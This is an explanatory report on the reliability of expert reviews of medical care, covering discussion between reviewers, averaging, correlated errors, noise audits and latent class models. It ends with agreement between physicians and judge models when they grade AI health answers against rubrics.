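Discussion is an obvious way to resolve a disagreement between two reviewers, but the agreement it produces may not mean that their ratings are more accurate. If one reviewer missed a blood result that the other noticed, discussing it should move their ratings closer to what any careful reader would say. They may also agree because one is senior or more confident, or because they compromise.

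Suppose reviewers A and B discuss the man with COPD. B persuades A that the blood gases were a clear warning, and both rate his care 2 out of 6. Reviewers C and D discuss the same record, and C persuades D that people with COPD can die even with good care, so both rate it 4. Each pair now agrees perfectly, but the hospital's verdict still depends on which pair reviewed the record, just as it previously depended on which physician did.

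An experiment published in 2000 measured the effect of discussion on reviewers' ratings. Thirteen board-certified physicians wrote 741 structured implicit reviews of 95 records of patients who had suffered severe adverse events in hospital, such as kidney failure, a dangerous potassium level or poisoning by the heart drug digoxin. Working alone, each physician first rated how far care had caused the event and how good the care had been. They then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

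For overall quality, reliability rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians who had taken part in different discussions. For whether care had caused the event, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs.

Subtracting the figure across pairs from the figure within pairs gives a rough idea of where the disagreement went.

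| Share of the variance in ratings of overall quality | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Common to physicians in different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Common only to the two members of a pair | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Particular to one physician | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Discussion removed about a third of the variation particular to one physician, but nearly all of that third reappeared as variation between pairs. The middle row was already 0.21 before the physicians discussed the record in question, presumably because they had picked up each other's standards from earlier cases.

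By these figures, the average of two ratings after a discussion has a reliability of about 0.22, compared with about 0.25 for the average of two ratings from physicians in different pairs, who have not discussed the record. The difference is too small to mean much, but the discussion takes both physicians' time and does not appear to make their joint verdict more reliable.

A large Dutch study of adverse events relied on such discussions. In *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2009), two physicians independently reviewed each of 4,272 records and followed a consensus procedure when they disagreed. Kappa between the two physicians was 0.64. For 119 records, the researchers compared one pair's result with that of a second pair, and kappa was 0.25. If the physicians' errors had been independent, pairs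 should have agreed with each other more than single physicians did. The confidence interval for the pairs' kappa is wide (0.05 to 0.45) because the sample was smaller, but even its upper end is well below 0.64. Zegers and colleagues conclude that two physicians with a consensus procedure are no more reliable than one physician.

Whole teams can develop their own standards too. In a Norwegian hospital trust, three teams reviewed the same 120 records for adverse events. Agreement was substantial between two teams that shared members, but only moderate in a comparison involving the third, which had different members.

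Agreement after discussion is a poor measure of reliability, although researchers sometimes report it as one. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, the low kappas between pairs of reviewers rose to between 0.62 and 0.76 after the reviewers rated the cases again. The later figures don't show that three other reviewers would have reached the same answers.

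Research funders have had similar results with panels that discuss grant proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites two earlier studies in which discussion reduced disagreement among panel members without making the final score more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

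Reviewers can still disagree after discussing a case together. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, an average of 49 surgeons and trainees gave anonymous verdicts on each of 22 cases after discussing them as a group. On average, half of them saw a quality problem in a given case. That share varied between cases with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which implies a kappa of only about 0.2 between any two participants. Anonymity may have made disagreement easier to express, since nobody had to contradict a senior colleague in public.

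Meetings could be more useful for agreeing on a standard that everyone then applies. Tuijn, Van Den Bergh and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, asked Dutch healthcare inspectors to discuss a set of cases and agree on how to rank them. After the meeting, the reliability of the inspectors' judgements was 0.59, the highest figure in the project, and their judgements were closest to the inspectorate's own standard. Rewording the inspection instrument did not help in a randomised trial. The evidence for the meeting is weaker because it comes from a before-and-after comparison.

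At a hospital in São Paulo, 24 staff who audited the completeness of medical records met regularly to settle how to apply the criteria. Mafra, Miraglia and colleagues (2020), in *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits*, found that agreement rose over the months. The odds of agreement were 27% lower when at least one of the auditors had missed the meeting. From the overall agreement of 71%, this would be a fall to about 64%. There was no comparison group, so the auditors may have improved through practice alone. But a meeting of the whole pool at least avoids the problem of separate pairs, because nobody is left with a different standard.

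### How many reviews a verdict needs

Averaging does not require reviewers to change their minds. If their errors are independent, harsh and lenient readings of the same record partly cancel out. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of reviews needed to reach a target reliability R when a single review has reliability r:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

| Reliability of one review | Where a figure like this occurred | Reviews for 0.8 | Reviews for 0.9 |
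|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Overall quality, across pairs, in the experiment with 13 physicians | 25 | 56 |
| 0.25 | Preventability of deaths, British and American reviews | 12 | 27 |
| 0.35 | Example in the 2019 review of preventable deaths | 8 | 17 |
| 0.65 | Explicit criteria in English hospitals, median | 3 | 5 |

The third row matches the 8 to 17 reviews that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues say a hospital would need before imposing sanctions or changing its procedures because of a single case. Doctors in the English hospitals took about 20 minutes per review, so 12 reviews of one death would take about four hours.

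When the verdict is yes or no, a hospital may prefer to know how many reviewers must say yes. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimated this number with a statistical model that infers reviewers' accuracy from their patterns of agreement. The average physician recognised 64% of true adverse events and correctly cleared 83% of the other cases. To be 95% sure that a case was an adverse event, a hospital would need three reviewers who all said it was.

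That rule depends on the sample, in which nearly half the cases were true adverse events by the model's estimate. If only 5% were, three unanimous reviewers of the same accuracy would be right about 74% of the time, and five would have to agree to pass 95%.

Comparing hospitals requires far fewer reviews per death than reaching a reliable verdict on each death. The 2019 review estimates that a comparison needs 200 to 300 reviews per hospital, and each of those can cover a different death. Reaching a reliable verdict on each of 250 deaths would take at least eight reviews per death, or 2,000 in total.

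Spreading a fixed number of reviews over more deaths also gives a hospital a more precise average. In the invented example from the first section, the variance was 100 between cases and 300 from noise. If a hospital pays for 252 reviews, the standard error of its average is about 1.3 points when 252 deaths are reviewed once each, and about 2.4 points when 21 deaths are reviewed 12 times each. The second error is larger because 21 deaths are a small sample, however well the reviewers judge them. As before, this assumes that the hospital's records go to many different reviewers.

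Two hundred or more reviews may be necessary because hospitals differ much less than patients do. If the target is again a reliability of 0.8, needing 200 to 300 reviews implies that differences between hospitals make up only 1% to 2% of the variance in single ratings. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues advise any programme to measure reliability in its own population.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

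All of these numbers assume that reviewers' errors are independent. The model of the 30 physicians depends heavily on this assumption. If 14 of the 30 physicians report an adverse event, the model puts the probability that one occurred above 99%, even though the other 16 disagree. This is because only about five of 30 independent physicians would report an adverse event by mistake if none had occurred. But 14 mistaken reports are more likely if something misleading in the record would fool many physicians at once.

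Suppose that the error in one review has variance s², and that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of c. The sum of k errors contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of cs². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

s²(c + (1 − c)/k)

If c is 0, the error variance is s²/k, as the Spearman-Brown formula assumes. Otherwise it never falls below cs², however many reviewers the hospital adds. The table below shows how much of the variance in the average rating reflects the true quality of care, if the variance of true quality is 100 and the error variance of one review is 300.

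| Number of reviews | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, no number of reviewers reaches 0.8.

An ordinary study of agreement would not reveal the problem, because it can't distinguish a shared error from a real difference between cases. With c at 0.2, researchers would measure an ICC of 0.40, because the shared error variance (60) would be counted with the true variance (100), making 160 of the total 400. They would calculate that six reviews are enough for a reliability of 0.8. Six other reviewers would produce similar averages, but only half of the variance in those averages would reflect the quality of care.

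Discussion raises c, the correlation between reviewers' errors. In the experiment with 13 physicians, the correlation for overall quality within pairs was about 0.24 before discussion and 0.49 afterwards, if what physicians in different pairs agree on is taken as the truth. Two paired physicians were therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones before discussion and 1.3 afterwards. A hospital that wants both discussion and averaging should collect the ratings first, and use the discussion to correct facts that somebody overlooked.

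Training could have the same effect. The instructors on the German course had rated the practice reports beforehand, so any mistake in their standard could have passed to everyone they taught. Reviewers will also tend to make the same errors if they all know that the patient died, or if the record they all read is missing the same conversation. Panels of judge models may share errors too. Choosing reviewers from different hospitals and professions might lower c, but it would not fill a gap in the record. To reduce errors that come from knowing the outcome, giving the existing reviewers a record that stops before the outcome is much more useful than adding reviewers.

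## Telling an ambiguous case from an unreliable reviewer

Averaging several reviews makes a rating more reliable, but it does not show why the reviewers disagreed. Reviewers A and B disagreed about the care of the man with COPD in the opening example. B may be harsh with every patient, A may have read the blood gas results in a hurry, or the record may be ambiguous enough to divide any group of competent physicians. The hospital should respond differently in each situation, but it cannot tell from a single pair of verdicts which one it faces.

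### Designs that separate the causes

If 30 physicians read the man's record, the hospital learns how much they disagree about his case, but not whether the harsh reviewers are harsh about every case. If A and B read the same 100 records, it learns whether B is harsher on average. But when they disagree about a record by more than that average, it can't tell whether other physicians would disagree too or whether A or B made a mistake. To separate these explanations, several reviewers have to read the same set of records, then reread some of them after long enough to forget what they wrote the first time.

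Physicians rarely have time to review the same cases repeatedly, but AI models can be run as often as needed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 models each score the same 977 Brazilian exam essays at least three times.

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named the different sources of disagreement. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. The table matches their terms to the terms for reviewers' ratings, using the definitions in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025).

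| Term in *Noise* | Meaning | Equivalent for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Some judges are harsher on average than others | Reviewer severity |
| Stable pattern noise | A judge reliably sees particular cases differently from other judges | Reviewer-by-case interaction |
| Occasion noise | A judge's verdict on the same case changes with mood, fatigue or haste | Inconsistency over time |

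Pattern noise without an adjective covers both of the last two rows. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each term is a standard deviation, so the formula adds variances, as the ICC does. In the invented example from the first section, the reviewer variance was 40 and the residual variance 260, so level noise is about 6 points, pattern noise about 16 and system noise about 17. Suppose that reviewers read some records twice and that the differences between their first and second ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points. Each difference contains the occasion noise of two readings, so the occasion variance is half of 16², or 128. That leaves 132 of the residual variance for stable differences of opinion about particular cases.

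People easily mistake one kind of noise for another. Dlugos and colleagues imagine two men with the same chest pain at a cardiology clinic. One leaves with a diagnosis of muscle strain and the other with a referral for an angiogram. They suggest that if the men saw different doctors, this could be level noise, meaning that one doctor is generally more cautious than the other. But the doctors could be equally cautious in general, and either might have decided differently on another day.

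A noise audit, the method that *Noise* recommends to organisations, can have the same limitation. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same data about one company. On average, two analysts' valuations differed by 44%. The audit showed that the firm had a problem, but because the analysts valued only one company, it could not show whether some of them were always optimistic or whether they disagreed about this company in particular.

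### One harsh reviewer and one divisive record

Suppose four reviewers rate the care in five records from 1 to 10, where 7 or more means satisfactory care.

| Record | A | B | C | D | B's rating plus 2 | Highest minus lowest after correcting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

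If the hospital had asked only A and B, records 1 and 5 would have looked alike, because A finds the care satisfactory in both and B finds it unsatisfactory. With all four reviewers, the hospital can see that B rates every record 2 points below the average of the other three. Once 2 points are added to B's ratings, all four reviewers find the care in record 1 satisfactory. They still disagree about record 5, where A and D find the care satisfactory and B and C do not.

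C's average is lower than D's (5.6 against 6.0) entirely because of record 5. On the other four records, C is as lenient as A. When reviewers have only a few records in common, one divisive record can make a reviewer look severe.

The table can't show whether the split over record 5 would last. If the reviewers read the record again a month later and score it 8, 4, 3 and 7, they have settled but different opinions. Scores of 4, 6, 8 and 5 would mean that they have no settled opinion of it. Even a lasting split doesn't show who is right, because C may have been the only one to notice a worrying blood test or may have misread the same line both times.

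The few studies with repeat readings suggest that inconsistency is a substantial part of the problem. Dlugos and colleagues found only three studies of medical decisions that demonstrated occasion noise. In one of them, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 cases at different times, and in 12 cases at least a fifth of the opinions changed.

The surgeons also disagreed with one another, and in eight cases the majority was smaller than 70%. If they had answered at random in those proportions each time, over 40% would have changed their answers in each of the eight cases. Only one case had that many changes, so part of the disagreement came from stable differences between the surgeons.

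### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When several reviewers have judged the same cases, we can learn about both the cases and the reviewers from their pattern of agreement, even though we can't look up the right answer about the quality of care. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the two together.

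Their model assumes that each case has a true category that nobody observes. For yes-or-no verdicts, it estimates the share of cases that are truly "yes" and two figures for each reviewer: how often the reviewer recognises a true "yes" and how often a true "no". The calculation can start by treating the majority verdict on each case as correct. It works out how accurate each reviewer would then be, uses those accuracies to recalculate the probability that each case is a "yes", and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. In each round, the verdicts of reviewers who seem more accurate count for more.

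This is a form of latent class analysis, which sorts cases into hidden categories. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) write in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the Dawid-Skene model is identical to the traditional latent class model when there are two categories.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe three radiologists who checked the X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it. Reader 2 seemed the least accurate, wrongly reporting thickening in 3.5% of the men without it, compared with about 1% for each of the others. The probabilities below follow from the published estimates.

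| Who reported thickening | Men | Probability that it was there |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 2 only | 59 | 6% |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | 27% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |

A majority vote would treat the first three rows alike. Under the model, a lone report from reader 2 is probably a false alarm, while a lone report from either of the others is a reason to look again.

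The method needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers produce a table with four cells, only three of which can vary freely once the total is fixed. The model has five unknowns: two accuracy figures for each reviewer and the share of true cases. Many different answers therefore fit equally well, which is why two reviews per death could not establish how many English hospital deaths were avoidable. Three reviewers give seven free numbers for seven unknowns. Four reviewers give 15 free numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves enough to test whether the model fits.

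Like the Spearman-Brown formula, the model assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Walter and Irwig point out that reviewers tend to make the same mistakes on borderline cases, which makes them look more accurate than they are. A reviewer who does not share those mistakes can look worse. Readers 1 and 3 may therefore have agreed because they made the same errors, and reader 2 may have used a different definition of thickening.

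### Strict reviewers and inaccurate ones

The latent class model in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* also estimated the accuracy of each of the 30 physicians. The model can separate a reviewer's severity from their accuracy, which isn't possible from the share of cases they flag alone. The table shows four of the physicians.

| Physician | Cases flagged as adverse events | True adverse events recognised | Other cases correctly cleared |
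|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 92% |
| 12 | 42% | 83% | 94% |
| 27 | 57% | 90% | 72% |
| 28 | 60% | 71% | 50% |

Physicians 27 and 28 flagged almost the same number of cases. Physician 27 seems strict but perceptive, and might do very well with a higher threshold. Physician 28 flagged half of the cases that were not adverse events, and a new threshold would probably not help much. Physician 1 flagged 6% of the true adverse events and 8% of the other cases, so, if the model is right, this physician's verdicts give almost no information about which cases were adverse events.

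### When the case itself is unclear

Dawid and Skene tried their model on the ratings of five anaesthetists, who assessed 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist assessed every patient three times, several weeks apart. Pullin and colleagues fitted a version of the model to these data and found almost no uncertainty about most patients' categories. But for one patient, they estimated a 61% probability of the second category and 39% of the first.

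A hospital could use such figures to find patients who need another opinion. But under the model, this patient belongs in one of the two categories, not between them, and the ratings do not reveal which one. The model also treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings as separate evidence, so if that anaesthetist had a fixed but mistaken view of a patient, the model would count it three times.

A later model called GLAD adds a term for how easy each case is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula:

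probability of a correct verdict = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease))

On a case with an ease of 2, a reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time and one with an ability of 0.5 is right 73% of the time. If the ease falls to 0.2, those figures fall to 60% and 52%, so even the more able reviewer does little better than chance. GLAD can therefore attribute a disagreement to the case rather than the reviewers. However, estimating the ease of each case takes several verdicts on it, and Pullin and colleagues warn that models with so many unknowns are difficult to fit to the small datasets common in medicine.

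GLAD still assumes that every case has one correct answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among people who label text, says that all models in this family share this assumption and treat disagreement as noise around a hidden label. The assumption is reasonable for pleural thickening, which is either there or not. It is less obviously true of "acceptable care", because two physicians can know all the facts and still differ over how much risk a team may take.

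*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to ratings of whether conversations with AI systems were safe. By the model's estimate, raters recognised unsafe conversations 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. The paper attributes this result to legitimate disagreement about what was safe, which the model wrongly treated as incompetence.

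### The Ottawa study of 480 deaths

Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) encountered the same difficulty in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, which examined all 480 deaths over three months at a hospital in Ottawa. A physician and a nurse each summarised the patient's record, noting any care that could have been better. Another physician combined the two summaries into one without judging the care. Four physicians, drawn at random from a pool of 13, then rated from 0 to 100 how preventable each death was.

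Four fifths of the 1,920 ratings were zero, and only 2.6% were above 50. The ICC of a single review was 0.14. Kobewka and colleagues report a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four reviews, but if the figure for one review is correct, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 4 × 0.14 / (1 + 3 × 0.14), or about 0.39. About 60% of the variance in the four-review averages would then be noise. The formula gives 0.68 for 13 reviews, so the published figure probably describes an average over all 13 physicians, although only four of them reviewed each death.

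Kobewka and colleagues then used latent class analysis to sort the deaths into two groups. They labelled one group, with 8.4% of the deaths (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 11.6%), "possibly preventable" and the other "nonpreventable".

| Rating from a single physician | "Possibly preventable" deaths | "Nonpreventable" deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 50% | 97% |
| 26–50 | 25% | 2% |
| Above 50 | 25% | 0.6% |

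If rating a death above 50 counts as recognising it, the bottom row means that a physician recognised deaths in the first group only 25% of the time. At that rate, all four physicians would miss nearly a third of these deaths (0.75⁴ = 0.32). The confidence interval runs from 0% to 32%, so the true rate could be lower.

This may be because the deaths themselves were unclear, rather than because the physicians performed poorly. Judging from the shares in the table, the average rating in the first group was around 30. If better care would have given each of these patients about a 30% chance of survival, the physicians who gave ratings below 50 were correct. The model can't distinguish this from a group of clearly preventable deaths that physicians usually fail to recognise as preventable. Kobewka and colleagues accept that the groups do not correspond to preventable and nonpreventable deaths,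 and say that better care would have prevented only some of the 8.4%.

The second group is much easier to interpret. Physicians almost always gave these deaths low ratings, and a hospital could reasonably take no action on them. The model placed 31 of the 480 deaths in the "possibly preventable" group. Only four of those were deaths where at least half of the reviewers thought both that the hospital could have acted differently and that the patient would probably still have been alive three months later.

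### Physicians judging AI answers

The same question arises when physicians judge AI systems' answers. HealthBench is a set of health conversations from OpenAI, with written criteria for judging AI replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering 34 of these criteria. Each judgement recorded whether an answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion.

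The identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variance in the labels, so differences in how strict the physicians were mattered even less than in the reviews of preventable deaths. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance, because answers meet some criteria much more often than others.

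Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, the difference ends up in the residual even if all the physicians agree about both.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, and the real physicians disagreed on 22.5%. Comparing these two rates, as kappa does, gives about 36% of the variance as common to physicians judging the same case. The criteria account for 16 of those 36 percentage points, leaving about 20 for real differences between answers. Disagreement other than severity then makes up about 61% of the variance instead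 of 81.8%, which is still by far the largest part.

The study can't divide that part any further. No physician judged the same case twice, so stable differences of opinion and momentary lapses can't be told apart. And 94.1% of the cases had only two judges, so most disagreements were one against one.

Borgohain and Mariathas did find one thing that made disagreement more likely. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it.

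| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to agreement, perhaps because the physicians were judging an answer. They can agree that it should have admitted uncertainty even if none of them knows what is wrong with the patient. In the same way, all nine members of an appropriateness panel can agree that a procedure is "uncertain". But if the patient's age or current medication is missing, each physician may assume something different and so judge the answer for a different patient.

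The evidence is observational, and the criteria may explain part of the difference. Physicians disagreed about whether an answer sought enough context in 30.0% of cases and about whether it expressed uncertainty properly in 19.2%, and the analysis of missing information did not adjust for this. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A better test would add the missing facts to a random half of the conversations and check whether physicians then agree more about the answers.

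### Recalibrating, informing or recording the split

If a reviewer is consistently harsh but ranks cases much as others do, the hospital can recalibrate that reviewer. It can show reviewer B that the other three score the same records 2 points higher, or add 2 points to B's scores afterwards. Recalibration would not help a reviewer like physician 28, whose verdicts have little to do with the cases. Such a reviewer needs retraining or reassignment.

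Recalibration doesn't help with inconsistency over time either. Averaging two readings does, and a different reviewer should do the second if possible. With the variances in the invented example, one review has a reliability of 0.25. Adding a second reading by the same reviewer raises it only to 0.30, because only the occasion noise shrinks. Adding one by a different reviewer raises it to 0.40.

If reviewers disagree because each has guessed at a missing fact, the solution is to find it. Te suggests that review forms ask partway through whether the reviewer needs more information to judge the care, and ask again at the end what further information they needed. The hospital could use those answers to decide whether to look for an unfiled X-ray report or question the staff before paying for more reviews. For an AI benchmark, the equivalent is to rewrite the conversation to include the patient's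 age or medication.

Some disagreements will remain after the reviewers have the same facts and have read the record more than once. These are hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried, using features such as the length and wording of the answers and criteria, and did only slightly better than chance. The hospital has to collect several independent verdicts to find such cases, and should then keep the verdicts and the reasons for them. After the correction for B's severity, record 5 has an average rating of 6, the same as a record that all four reviewers rated 6. The average would suggest mediocre care, but two reviewers thought the care was satisfactory and two did not. AI developers face a similar choice between labelling disputed answers as disputed and dropping them from the training data.

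## How far experts and AI models agree when they grade AI answers by rubric

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, so people who use one to grade AI answers should agree more closely than physicians who judge a patient's care freely. They usually do, but the size of the difference depends on what the graders have to judge for each criterion.

### From marks to a score

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 items. The expert gives each item a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, positive if it describes what a good answer contains and negative if it describes a mistake. Each item should cover a single point and be clear enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it.

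A person or a judge model then marks each item as met or not met. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, turn the marks into a score with a common formula:

score = sum of the weights of the items met / sum of the positive weights

A negative result counts as 0.

Suppose the man with COPD from the opening example is on his second day in hospital, and a junior doctor asks an AI model about him. The model answers that his blood gases need action now and that he may need a ventilation mask. It adds that anxiety may be contributing to his fast breathing, and that a senior colleague should see him if he tires. Reviewers A and B grade the answer.

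| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the blood gases need action now | 9 | Met | Met |
| Suggests ventilation through a mask | 8 | Met | Met |
| Advises early contact with intensive care | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Asks for the missing X-ray result | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Blames the fast breathing on anxiety | −8 | Not met | Met |

A gives the answer 23/26, or 88%, and B gives it 9/26, or 35%. Both have read the answer carefully, and they agree on three of the five items. They differ on whether "a senior colleague" means intensive care and whether "may be contributing" counts as blaming anxiety. These differences are small, but the two items are weighted heavily enough to produce a gap of 54 points.

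Some benchmarks score differently. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 unweighted items for every case. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives no points to an answer that contains any of its listed safety-critical errors, so a dispute over one error can decide the whole score.

### What macro-F1 measures

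Some studies of AI graders report macro-F1 instead of kappa or alongside it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is the share of all "met" marks, counting both graders' marks together, that were on items both graders marked as met.

The 2025 HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed give realistic numbers for an example. Physicians marked 77% of items as met, and two physicians who judged the same item disagreed 22% of the time. If the two are equally strict, 100 items look like this:

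| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| A: not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 78%. F1 is 132/154 = 0.86 for "met" and 24/46 = 0.52 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.69. Chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, so kappa is about 0.38. This kappa follows from Borgohain and Mariathas's figures, though they do not report it.

A grader who marked every item as met would agree with A on 77 of the 100 items, almost as many as B does, but would score only 0.44 on macro-F1 and 0 on kappa.

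If two graders mark the same number of items as met, the definitions give a simple relation:

macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

Agreement no better than chance therefore gives a macro-F1 of 0.5, and a macro-F1 of 0.8 means a kappa of only 0.6. If one grader is stricter than the other, kappa is slightly higher than the formula implies. The formula lets readers compare AI benchmarks with the medical studies, although kappa still depends on how many rubric items the answers meet.

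### Agreement between experts on single items

The HealthBench kappa of about 0.38 is only a little above Goldman's mean of 0.31 for physicians who judged care freely. Macro-F1 between HealthBench physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes, or roughly 0.14 to 0.46 in kappa. The wording of the criteria may be one reason agreement is not higher. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria, and by majority vote the models labelled 70% of them normative, meaning that a grader must judge how good something is and not just whether it is present.

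Graders seem to agree more on items written for one specific case. In ClinConsensus, two separate groups of physicians marked the same 82,500 items, which covered the answers of 11 AI models to 250 cases. One group had 90 members, mostly residents, and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. Both groups had checkers as well as annotators, so two physicians working alone might agree less.

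Agreement also varied with the AI model that wrote the answers, from a macro-F1 of 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians often disagreed about answers that were plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. The mix of physicians also differed between models, which may explain some of the variation.

Lawyers and financial experts agree with each other about as well as physicians do. On 101 PRBench tasks, Akyürek and colleagues report a kappa of 0.589 and a macro-F1 of 0.813 between two experts. If both figures come from the same table of marks, they are slightly inconsistent, because a macro-F1 of 0.813 requires a kappa of at least 0.63. The true kappa is probably around 0.6.

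Two physicians agreed much more closely on LiveMedBench, with a macro-F1 of 0.89, or a kappa of about 0.78. These figures come from only 292 items, which a language model wrote by breaking down advice that physicians had given online. For many such items, the grader judges whether the answer names a particular diagnosis or treatment.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, published in November 2026, provides the clearest evidence that the kind of item matters. Three senior physicians independently marked 1,296 items on one model's interpretations of real laboratory reports, and a judge model marked the same items.

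| What the item concerns | Items | Mean kappa, physicians | Kappa, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating an index or score | 120 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Making a listed critical error | 297 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Identifying relevant findings | 174 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Matching the findings to published evidence | 318 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Recommending next steps | 234 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 153 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
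| All items | 1,296 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Agreement is highest where graders check a number and lowest where they decide whether the reasoning suits the patient. The rarity of some items can't explain this pattern, because the published F1 scores imply that the answers met about half of the items on applying evidence, which favours a high kappa, and made only about 6% of the critical errors listed in the rubric.

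The physicians' figures look better than ordinary agreement between two people because Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with a reference based on the other two. A fourth physician decided the items on which those two disagreed, so each physician was in effect compared with a panel of three. A kappa of 0.81 against such a panel corresponds to about 0.7 between two individuals if physicians make mistakes at random, but to 0.81 if all their disagreements are on items where everyone is guessing.

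Two studies outside this group fit the same pattern. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked yes-or-no items on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, with a kappa of 0.82. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct, with a mean kappa of 0.61. They agreed less on how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

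### Agreement between experts and judge models

Judge models often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In the table, "about" marks kappa values converted from macro-F1 for studies that report only macro-F1.

| Benchmark | Kappa between experts | Kappa between judge model and experts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas | About 0.38 | About 0.42 (GPT-4.1) |
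| Zheng and colleagues | About 0.54 | About 0.49 and 0.57 (GPT-5.1), 0.62 and 0.69 (trained judge) |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.60 (o4-mini) |
| Yan and colleagues | About 0.78 | About 0.52 (GPT-4.1) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.81 (one physician against a panel) | 0.86 (gpt-oss-120b) |
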